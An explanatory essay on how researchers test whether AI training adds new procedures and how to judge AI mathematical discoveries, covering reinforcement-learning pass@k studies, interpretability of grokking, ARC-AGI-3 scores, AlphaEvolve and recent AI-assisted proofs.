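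Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 30 are invalid and 50 are copied from the training data. If only 12 of the remaining 20 are distinct, the score is 0.12.

Models trained the usual way, by predicting one token at a time, scored poorly, mostly because they copied. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the order of the words causes this. In sibling discovery the parent comes last, so during training the model can fill it in from the two children before it. The model then has to learn which children belong together pair by pair, and never learns to choose a parent first and then two of its children. With 10 parents that have 100 children each, there are 1,000 parent-child links but 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

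Training the same model to predict several tokens at once made it copy less. For a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, this training raised the score nearly fivefold on sibling and triangle discovery. It also helped to put a string of random characters before each training example and a new string before each output. The researchers say they don't fully understand why the random strings help.

The score can only reward recombination and exploration. An output that breaks the rules of the task counts as invalid, so a system that invented a better task would score zero. The researchers acknowledge that they leave out transformational creativity.

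These results concern a way of training, and the largest model tested was small even by 2025 standards. The study did not cover reinforcement learning or models that write out their reasoning, and the researchers expect the gap between the two training methods to narrow with more data. The scores therefore can't be applied to a current commercial model. The results do show that having all the parts in its weights doesn't guarantee that a model will combine them.

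### Problems that need another method

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns Boden's types into a mathematics test. Its forty problem generators cover six areas of mathematics and let the researchers control which methods a model is trained on and which the test requires.

| Split | Example of a training problem | Example of a test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
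| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 each of a, b and c |

Listing cases can solve the last training problem but not the test problem next to it, which has no fixed length. The shortcut is to count all the words and subtract the impossible ones. Three letters make 3ⁿ words of length n, and the supply of letters rules out only the three that repeat a single letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

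Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights. The model attempts problems, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Each experiment used 1,000 training problems.

| Experiment | Change on familiar problems | Change on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: logic puzzles | Up 61 points | Up 53 points |
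| Exploratory: geometry | Up 31 points | Up 8 points |
| Compositional: divisors and polynomial roots | Gains on the separate skills | None |
| Transformative: matrix rank | Up 56 points | Down 30 points, from 70% |

In other compositional experiments, the model often scored above 69% on the separate skills. On rotated polygons, for example, training raised its score by nearly 70 points, from 13%. But it usually gained only a few points when it had to combine skills. The largest gain on combined problems was 15 points, and replacing either skill in that pair with a similar one reduced the gain. On most transformative problems, the score stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points on one set, but the model was still using the ordinary method, which happened to work on some of the easier variants.

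OMEGA concludes that reinforcement learning struggles to produce new patterns of reasoning. In its matrix result, the model solved 70% of the supposedly transformative problems before the training began, which suggests more specifically that it already had a method that worked and the training pushed it towards a worse one. OMEGA calls a pattern "new" if it was absent from 1,000 practice problems, even if it appeared in the text on which the model originally trained.

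Even the transformative solutions are recombinations if the primitives are small enough. One training problem asks for the roots of a cubic equation, and trying fractions finds them: 5, 3 and −4/9. The matching test problem is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x = 4, which has no root that is a fraction. Substituting x = t − 2/t makes almost everything cancel:

t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4

This is a quadratic equation in t⁵. One solution is t⁵ = 8, which gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. Substitution, multiplying out brackets and solving a quadratic are all school algebra, and the hard part is thinking of the substitution x = t − 2/t. Whether someone calls the solution a recombination or new depends on whether they take those steps or whole methods as the primitives.

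Later results differ in part. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion weights to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model practised features such as gravity and moving containers one at a time. Its score on combinations it had never practised rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. The researchers suggest that code is easier to combine than proofs because a program can include both pieces, whereas a proof may need a new idea to connect them. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, a 2026 paper, likewise found that models trained by reinforcement learning were less prone to copy common combinations from training than models that learned from examples. In the bouncing-ball tests, however, scores on transformative problems stayed near zero. One of these problems used starting positions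 that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) repeated the OMEGA tests on models about the same size as the original one, and counted a compositional problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. The models solved 56% of a sample of these problems both before and after standard reinforcement learning. Of 100 transformative problems, the base model already solved 42, and none of the versions solved 34 of the others. This scoring is more generous than the original, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it hard to claim that models of this size can't solve such problems at all.

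None of these scores comes from a leading commercial model. The original study tested four strong models, including o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only on problems of increasing complexity, and their accuracy fell towards zero. Those models are now well out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, so current models would probably do much better on OMEGA too. But an olympiad score can't replace results on OMEGA's splits, because outsiders don't know which methods GPT-5.5 had already been trained on.

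## Testing whether training has added a procedure

One correct answer does not show that a model has a procedure. Suppose a model correctly outputs 1,888,264 for 4,817 times 392. It may have multiplied the numbers or repeated a line from its training data. A tester can find out by asking for a thousand other products that the data do not contain. A model that has only stored answers will get nearly all of them wrong.

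Even if the model gets the test problems right, the latest round of training may not have added the procedure. Perhaps the model could already multiply before that training, but did so in only one attempt out of a thousand and guessed in the rest. If training raises the number to 900, users will notice a huge improvement, but the model is using an old procedure more often. The tester therefore also needs to know what the model could do before the training.

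### A method found inside a network

The most direct evidence comes from examining a network's internals to work out how it computes its answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a small network trained on addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

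The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

The method it had learned can be pictured as adding angles on a dial with 113 marks. The number 100 is at an angle of 100 × 360/113, or 318.6°, and 50 is at 159.3°. The angles add up to 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°. A full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the sum ends up at 117.9°, the angle of 37.

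The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 100 and 50 this gives 0.75 × (−0.94) − (−0.66) × 0.35, or about −0.47, which is the cosine of 117.9°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, so the right answer scores 1 and all others score less.

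On this dial, however, 38 would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's score to tell the two apart. The network instead used five faster dials, on which adding 1 moves the pointer by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks, and added up their scores. If the five dials count equally, three candidates for 100 + 50 score as follows.

| Answer | 14 marks | 35 marks | 41 marks | 42 marks | 52 marks | Total |
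|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The answer 45 almost ties with 37 on the first dial, but the second dial rules it out.

To test whether the network depended on these five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network's error much larger, while removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%.

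Nobody had written this method into the training program, and the examples only paired sums with their answers. Training had therefore added a procedure that was new relative to the code and the examples, though not to mathematics. The training set-up also seems to favour this method. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a simpler network whose weights researchers can work out on paper, and the solution again consists of waves whose frequencies depend on the modulus.

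Accuracy jumped well after the method had begun to form. Nanda and colleagues found that the network mostly memorised for the first 1,400 passes and built up the trigonometric method between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its score on unseen sums hardly moved. The score rose only after a penalty on large weights, part of the training rule, had cleared away the memorised answers. Someone who tested the network at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had no general procedure, although most of one was already in the weights.

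Later work found that two networks trained on the same task can give identical answers by different procedures. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that some networks use the method above, which they called the "clock", while others use a less familiar one, the "pizza". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that a single network can also run several methods in parallel. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations, such as applying one reshuffling after another, for which the simple waves of modular addition are not enough.

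Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network on one task, and they expected larger models to contain more and larger mechanisms. Researchers studying language models therefore mostly compare what a model can do before and after training.

### Counting attempts before and after

Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training rewards only what the model has already produced, so it may seem unable to add anything new.

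Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model (the model before the later training) might solve a problem once in a thousand attempts, so p = 0.001. With k = 1,000, pass@k is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If reinforcement learning raises p to 0.5, the model becomes 500 times more likely to solve the problem on a single attempt. But a thousand samples from the base model would probably have included a correct solution already.

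In practice, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include at least one of those:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong attempts) ÷ (ways to choose k of all n)

If one attempt in ten is correct, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained versions did better when k was small, but as k grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The table gives one model's scores on 821 mathematics problems held out from its training.

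| Steps of reinforcement learning | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The training made the model much more reliable but reduced the number of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

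Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning of the time did not give models new ways of reasoning. They also found that a base model assigned high probability to its trained version's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised pass@k at every k, but the new methods came from the stronger model.

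### Lucky guesses and rare successes

A base model can also reach a right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed.

Yue and colleagues knew about this problem and read the working behind answers to the hardest questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it had solved on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for five of six on AIME. A correct program is also harder to guess, because it has to pass a set of tests, and the base models overtook the trained models on programming too. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

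But one of the solutions printed as an example of correct reasoning contains two mistakes. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four items on a list. The base model chose a valid formula, then added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracted 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancelled, so it reached the right answer, 73. A reader could fairly credit the model with knowing the method, but not with carrying it out correctly.

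Pass@k can also miss a method the model has, because a rare success may not occur in a limited number of attempts.

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can take models past what their base versions manage. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for much longer than usual, on a wide range of tasks, and reported solutions that the base model did not find even with many attempts. Sun and colleagues point out that the gains came on tasks where the base model did badly, such as puzzles with letters on a grid. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, they tested a model with 4 billion weights on a family of puzzles called Manufactoria-HAS. The model never fully solved any of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each, but it solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. If the base model failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably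 below 1 in 4,000. That rate may not have been zero, but the change is too large to dismiss as a slightly better use of old solutions.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides. It argues that early training concentrates on solutions that already work, which can narrow the range of problems a model solves, while longer training leads the model to explore and can widen that range again. The run in the table above stopped at 450 steps, so it may have covered only the early stage.

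An average can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some that were unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. Some of this movement is probably chance. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, then almost half the time only one of two rounds of 256 attempts will include a solution. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment in the same paper, in which training only on problems the model could not initially solve raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

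*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports higher pass@256 for three model families. Its method includes teacher guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, so some of the new procedures may have come from the teacher.

### Teaching the parts and withholding the combination

Nobody can be sure which ordinary mathematics problems a base model has already seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this uncertainty by inventing functions that change strings of letters and giving them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught a model to predict the result of each function on its own, while showing it the definition. Then they hid the definitions and tested whether the model could apply one function to the result of another.

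A blog post about the work, also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), gives a sample problem in which the model must predict func_2(func_16("tiheass"), 3). Suppose func_16 reverses a string and func_2 repeats it the given number of times. The model then has to remember both functions and apply the inner one first, getting "ssaehit" and then "ssaehitssaehitssaehit".

Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training also included some problems with two functions, the model learned to solve combinations it had not practised, including longer chains. It did not learn this from imitating its own correct solutions to the same kind of problem. The ability gained through reinforcement learning also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as long as the model had already learned that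 game's basic skills.

Yuan and colleagues also measured pass@k. The base model caught up with the trained model on single functions after enough attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed well ahead on chains of three or more functions. Training had given the model a general way of working through nested functions, which counts as a procedure because it works on chains the model has never seen. It is still a recombination if the single functions and the rule for nesting them are taken as the primitives.

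A withheld combination is a good test only if solving it requires both parts. If func_2 leaves a string unchanged, a model that ignores it will still get the right answer. When *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reused these functions, it removed the ones that duplicated another function or left most strings unchanged, and kept only chains in which every function affected the final answer. It also put all orderings of the same functions in either the training set or the test set, so that no test problem was just a reordered training problem.

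*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. The problems it used chain together several small calculations, each of which the model could do separately. If the earlier supervised training (on worked examples) included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. If it included none, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the reinforcement learning itself used multi-part problems.

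*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one appears in the next. Training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. But in the OMEGA tests by Sun and colleagues, models trained on skills separately seldom combined them. The difference fits a finding in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) that practice on combined tasks helps with the separate skills more than practice on the separate skills helps with combined tasks.

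A model that handles longer chains may only be repeating one step more often. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) therefore looked at the structure of solutions to Countdown. The expressions (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) and 1 + (2 × (3 + 4)) use the same numbers, but the first splits into two equal halves and the second nests each part inside the next. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems that needed structures absent from their training. They mastered shallow, balanced expressions first and remained unreliable on those with most of the operations nested on the right.

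### When supervised training fails to carry over

A model trained on worked examples of the full task can score highly without learning a general procedure. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, showed this with biographies of invented people. Their questions required a model to combine facts stored in its weights with facts in the prompt. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor, where the prompt names the editor and the model has to remember who the partner is.

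The researchers trained one model on worked examples of such combined questions and another on the two skills separately (answering from memory and answering from the prompt). They then tested both models on the combined questions.

| Test questions | Trained on combined questions | Trained on separate skills |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of relations seen in training, with new people | 90% | 35% |
| New sequence of relations seen in training | 76% | 28% |
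| At least one relation never used in a training question | 18% | 24% |

The abstract contrasts the 90% with the 18%, which it describes as the score on new facts and reasoning paths. But the model scored 76% on new combinations of familiar relations, so it had learned more than a list of fixed sequences. What it couldn't handle was a relation that had never come up in its training questions. (An appendix gives 8% where the main results have 18%, but either figure is a collapse.)

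Reinforcement learning on combined questions then helped the second model much more than the first. It nearly doubled the second model's scores, and the trained model still outperformed the version from before this training when both had 512 attempts. The first model's earlier version matched its trained version after about 32 attempts. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can build a new combined skill only if the model has first mastered the separate ones.

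Before reinforcement learning, 86% of the second model's persistent errors began with a fact it should have read in the prompt, usually early in its working. Afterwards, 70% began with a fact it had to remember, usually near the end. This suggests that the model had learned to connect the two sources and was now limited mainly by its memory. However, all the models in the study were small, with at most 3 billion weights.

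### Qu's two measurements

These experiments disagree partly because their models started from different places. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens what a model can already do, but may add new behaviour on tasks just beyond its reach. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, turns this idea into two measurements to make before the training:

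- Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts.
- Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each step when someone tells it which step to take and supplies the intermediate result. A single weak step can block a solution, so Qu uses the score on the weakest one.

If the model often succeeds at both the steps and the whole task, Qu expects reinforcement learning to make existing solutions more frequent, which she calls amplification. If the model can do every step but almost never produces a full solution, the task is composition-limited, and successful training would add a way of joining the steps. If the model can't do some of the steps either, the task is acquisition-limited, and the model probably needs other training first. If the model solves the whole task but fails the steps, this suggests that the tester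 has chosen the wrong steps or that the model is using a shortcut.

Qu tested this on three small models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and then applying G gives 12134. Each problem needed two to four operations, including both F and G. An attempt counted as correct only if every intermediate string was right, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt at unseen problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

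| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Two of the three models knew both operations but never produced a full solution, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward. The third, Gemma, had also failed all 9,600 attempts at the unseen problems, but Qu found that it had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

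This helps to explain how both sides of the dispute can be right. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, as the sceptics say. But once a method that works by chance on a few problems is rewarded, the model can apply it to many problems it had never solved. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen2.5 model with 300 combinations could solve 53% of the unseen problems in 64 attempts, and afterwards it could solve 97%, so only some of its successful solutions were new.

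The evidence for primitive coverage is weaker. Models trained on G only inside combinations scored 1% or less when tested on G alone, yet they used it correctly in some full solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts. She also has no principled way to set the boundaries between the regimes. Ordinary mathematics is harder to measure than these strings because one problem can have several good solutions with different steps.

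### Learning during a run

A system can also learn a procedure while it is running, without any change to its weights. The computer scientist François Chollet set a demanding standard for testing this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of an ability to learn, because developers can supply the skill through training data or write it into the program. A better test uses tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, because developers may have prepared the system for a task they already knew.

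The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applies this idea in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by acting. People can solve all the games. In the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* paper of March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.37%, and a revision in April reported 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

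On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, each obtained with a different harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, passing on what happens and returning the model's moves. The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is meant to treat all companies' models alike. The Provider Adapter harness, which gave the higher score, uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's working text as it fills up during a long run.

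The lower score is the one to use when comparing Astra with other models. The higher score measures a larger system that includes OpenAI's software. Additional training cannot explain the 37-point gap, since both scores were for the same model. Better record-keeping may account for much of it, because a player that loses track of what it tried an hour ago has to rediscover the same rule. Self-modifying agents similarly raised their scores by rewriting their scaffolds while their weights stayed fixed.

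Both scores are far above the March results, but neither fully meets Chollet's standard. The foundation does not publish the games it uses for these scores, so each game may well have been new to OpenAI, but developers had known the format for at least five months and could have built many practice games like it. The results are good evidence that a system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game of this type. A type of task that its developers had not prepared for would be a harder test.

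Such a system keeps what it learns in the text and notes from the run. To check whether these contain a procedure, a tester can copy them into a fresh run and give the system a later level of the same game that it has not seen, then try the same level in another fresh run without them. If the system plays well only with the notes, they contained the procedure, and deleting them will remove it.

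## Judging a claimed discovery

A system can have a working procedure and still discover nothing, because what it finds is wrong, or has been in print for forty years, or interests nobody. Five questions deal with most claims, and it saves work to take them in this order:

1. Is the result correct?
2. Had anyone published it before?
3. What did people supply, and how much searching did the result take?
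4. Is the central idea new, or did the system move a known tool to a new place?
5. Has the result led to further work?

Correctness comes first because a wrong result is nearly always new and would pass a test of originality. Earlier publication comes next because a single old paper can show that the result isn't new. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had got a language model to solve Erdős problem 333. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had settled the problem himself. By 4 January the pair had a proof of problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. Software confirmed the proof's logic, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The last two questions need specialists, and the fifth may take years to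 answer.

### How patent examiners separate the questions

European patent law excludes mathematical methods as such, so nobody can patent a theorem under it. But the European Patent Office separates two questions that people arguing about AI usually treat as one.

To judge novelty, a patent examiner compares the invention with everything that was publicly available before the filing date, one document at a time. The invention lacks novelty only if a single earlier document discloses all its features. Suppose someone claims a bicycle lamp with a dynamo, a battery and a sensor that switches it on at dusk. One earlier document describes a bicycle lamp with a dynamo and a battery, and another describes a street lamp with a dusk sensor. Neither document describes all three parts together, so the claimed lamp is new.

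To judge inventive step, the examiner may combine documents. The examiner usually starts from the closest one, here the older bicycle lamp, and states the problem that the difference solves, which is that riders forget to turn the light on. The examiner then asks whether an ordinary specialist with this problem would have added the sensor. Asking only whether the specialist could have added it would be too weak a test, because a specialist could combine any two documents in the archive. The lamp probably fails even if the examiner avoids hindsight, which the Office's Guidelines for Examination warn against because almost any invention looks like a short series of easy steps once someone has seen it.

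The guidelines distinguish a combination from a mere aggregation. In a combination, the parts affect each other and together produce an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. One example is a medicine that mixes a painkiller with a tranquilliser. The tranquilliser relieves no pain by itself, but it strengthens the painkiller in a way nobody could have predicted. The example of an aggregation is a sausage machine made of a known mincer beside a known filler. Each does its usual job, so the examiner judges them separately, and if both are obvious, the machine is not an invention.

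"It only joined known ideas" is an objection to the inventive step, so replying that the theorem was new doesn't answer it. The distinction between combination and aggregation is less useful for judging proofs than machines, because the parts of a proof nearly always depend on each other, and removing one lemma usually breaks the proof. Most of the argument is therefore about whether a specialist would have joined those parts.

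### AM and the language it was written in

In his 1976 Stanford thesis, Douglas Lenat described AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical ideas. It started with about 115 simple concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for making new concepts, finding examples of them and deciding which to pursue. It had no built-in concept of number, but it arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

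One of AM's rules was to look at extreme cases. Once AM could list the divisors of a number, the rule led it to numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor, and the numbers with exactly two are the primes. The same rule also led it to numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat learned afterwards that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had already studied these.

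AM fails the second question as a contribution to mathematics, because it could not prove anything and mathematicians already knew the best concepts it produced. The interesting claim was that general rules had taken a program from sets to number theory. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's published claims with his own detailed description of the program. Some of the rules were much less general than he had suggested, and others were too vague for anyone to rebuild. The rule behind the step to numbers looked as if Lenat had tailored it to that result. Lenat could also interrupt a run and direct AM to a concept.

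Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation the same year, in "Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work". AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language whose basic operations are close to those of mathematics, and it made new concepts by altering these programs. The test for whether two lists are equal shows why this worked so well. In words, it is roughly

two lists are equal if their first items are equal **and** the rest of each list is equal

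with two empty lists counting as equal. Delete the condition about first items, and the test now accepts [a, b, c] and [7, 7, 2], because it only checks that the lists run out together. It has become a test for equal length. Choose one standard list for each length, and those lists can serve as the natural numbers.

AM's discovery of numbers was a large step from its list of 115 concepts, but a small one if the baseline includes Lisp, because it then took only one deletion and one rule. AM still had to make the deletion and follow it up, but Lenat's choice of language had made a good result likely. Lenat and Brown's explanation also accounts for why AM stopped producing useful concepts. As its concepts moved further from Lisp's basic operations, their definitions grew longer, and small changes to long programs mostly produced nonsense.

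### Forty-eight multiplications

Whether AlphaEvolve set a record depends on the choice of baseline. Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025. It keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to propose changes, and retains the versions that score well on an automatic test. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The company presented this as the first improvement in 56 years on the German mathematician Volker Strassen's method for this setting.

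The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

But Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that needs only 48. It rests on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

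The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be reused. Each of the sixteen entries of the answer needs two new products, which makes 32. Each of the four rows and four columns needs two more, which adds 16, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

Winograd's identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂. That holds for numbers but usually not for matrices, so his method doesn't work when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks too, and when applied recursively five times to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

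| Baseline | Best earlier count | Does 48 beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 46 (Waksman) | No |
| Methods that also work on blocks, for complex numbers | 49 (Strassen) | Yes |

In 2022 AlphaTensor, another DeepMind system, found a block method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The word "first" is therefore defensible only with its conditions attached. A month after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one that also needs 48 multiplications but no complex numbers, so the original scheme looks more like a good starting point than a finished result.

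People had supplied the automatic test and a first search program, which looked for schemes by gradually adjusting numbers. AlphaEvolve rewrote the search program, and the new version found the scheme. The inventive part is arguably the improved search program.

### Two verdicts on one experiment

In May 2026, the mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers ran an experiment whose parts received quite different verdicts. He gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro open problems from a paper by Mel Nathanson about the sizes of sets of sums. If a member can be added to itself, the set {0, 1, 2} has five different sums of two members, and {0, 1, 3} has six. Part of the question is how efficiently someone can construct a set with prescribed properties.

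Nathanson had an exponential bound for one problem and asked whether anyone could improve it. According to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, the model returned a construction with a quadratic bound, the best possible, after 17 minutes. (Ignoring constants, at size 30 an exponential such as 2³⁰ is over a billion, while 30² is 900.) It replaced one component of Nathanson's proof with a more efficient one that is well known in combinatorics. Like the bicycle lamp, the result combines known parts, but it has a better claim to inventiveness because using that component here wasn't obvious.

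A generalised version was harder. Gowers gave the model a proof by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, and asked for an improvement. Rajagopal called the first improvement a "routine modification" of his work. Gowers then asked for a much stronger bound, and in about an hour the model had replaced Rajagopal's exponential bound with a polynomial one. It did this by fitting certain algebraic structures into a much smaller range of numbers while keeping the properties the proof needs. Rajagopal said this idea was, as far as he could tell, "completely original", and that he would have been proud to find it after a week or two.

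Rajagopal also said that the proof used methods similar to his own. The two remarks are compatible, because an original idea can fit into a borrowed framework. He is an excellent judge of how far the idea is from his proof, but his memory can't replace a literature search. Gowers said the result would make a reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD and rated his own mathematical contribution as zero. The record should still include that he picked the problem, supplied the right paper and decided to ask again after the first success, although none of these steps contained the idea.

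### The unit-distance counterexample

Later that month, OpenAI announced a much more significant result. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/5, it has twelve. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A spacing of 1/65 gives 36. Grids chosen this way produce many such pairs for large n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement produces substantially more.

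On 20 May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample from an internal model. It uses algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers, to build arrangements with many more unit distances than the grid for infinitely many values of n. These arrangements have too many points to draw. ScienceAlert reports that even an improved version by the mathematician Will Sawin only starts to beat the grid at around 10^2,000,000 points.

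Nine mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, which also contains a shorter human version. Gowers wrote there that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* reports that Daniel Litt called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. The same article argues that the model cleverly applied existing ideas from several subfields but introduced no new technique. Gowers also noted that many of the ideas were already in the literature, so an expert would need at most a hint to look something up.

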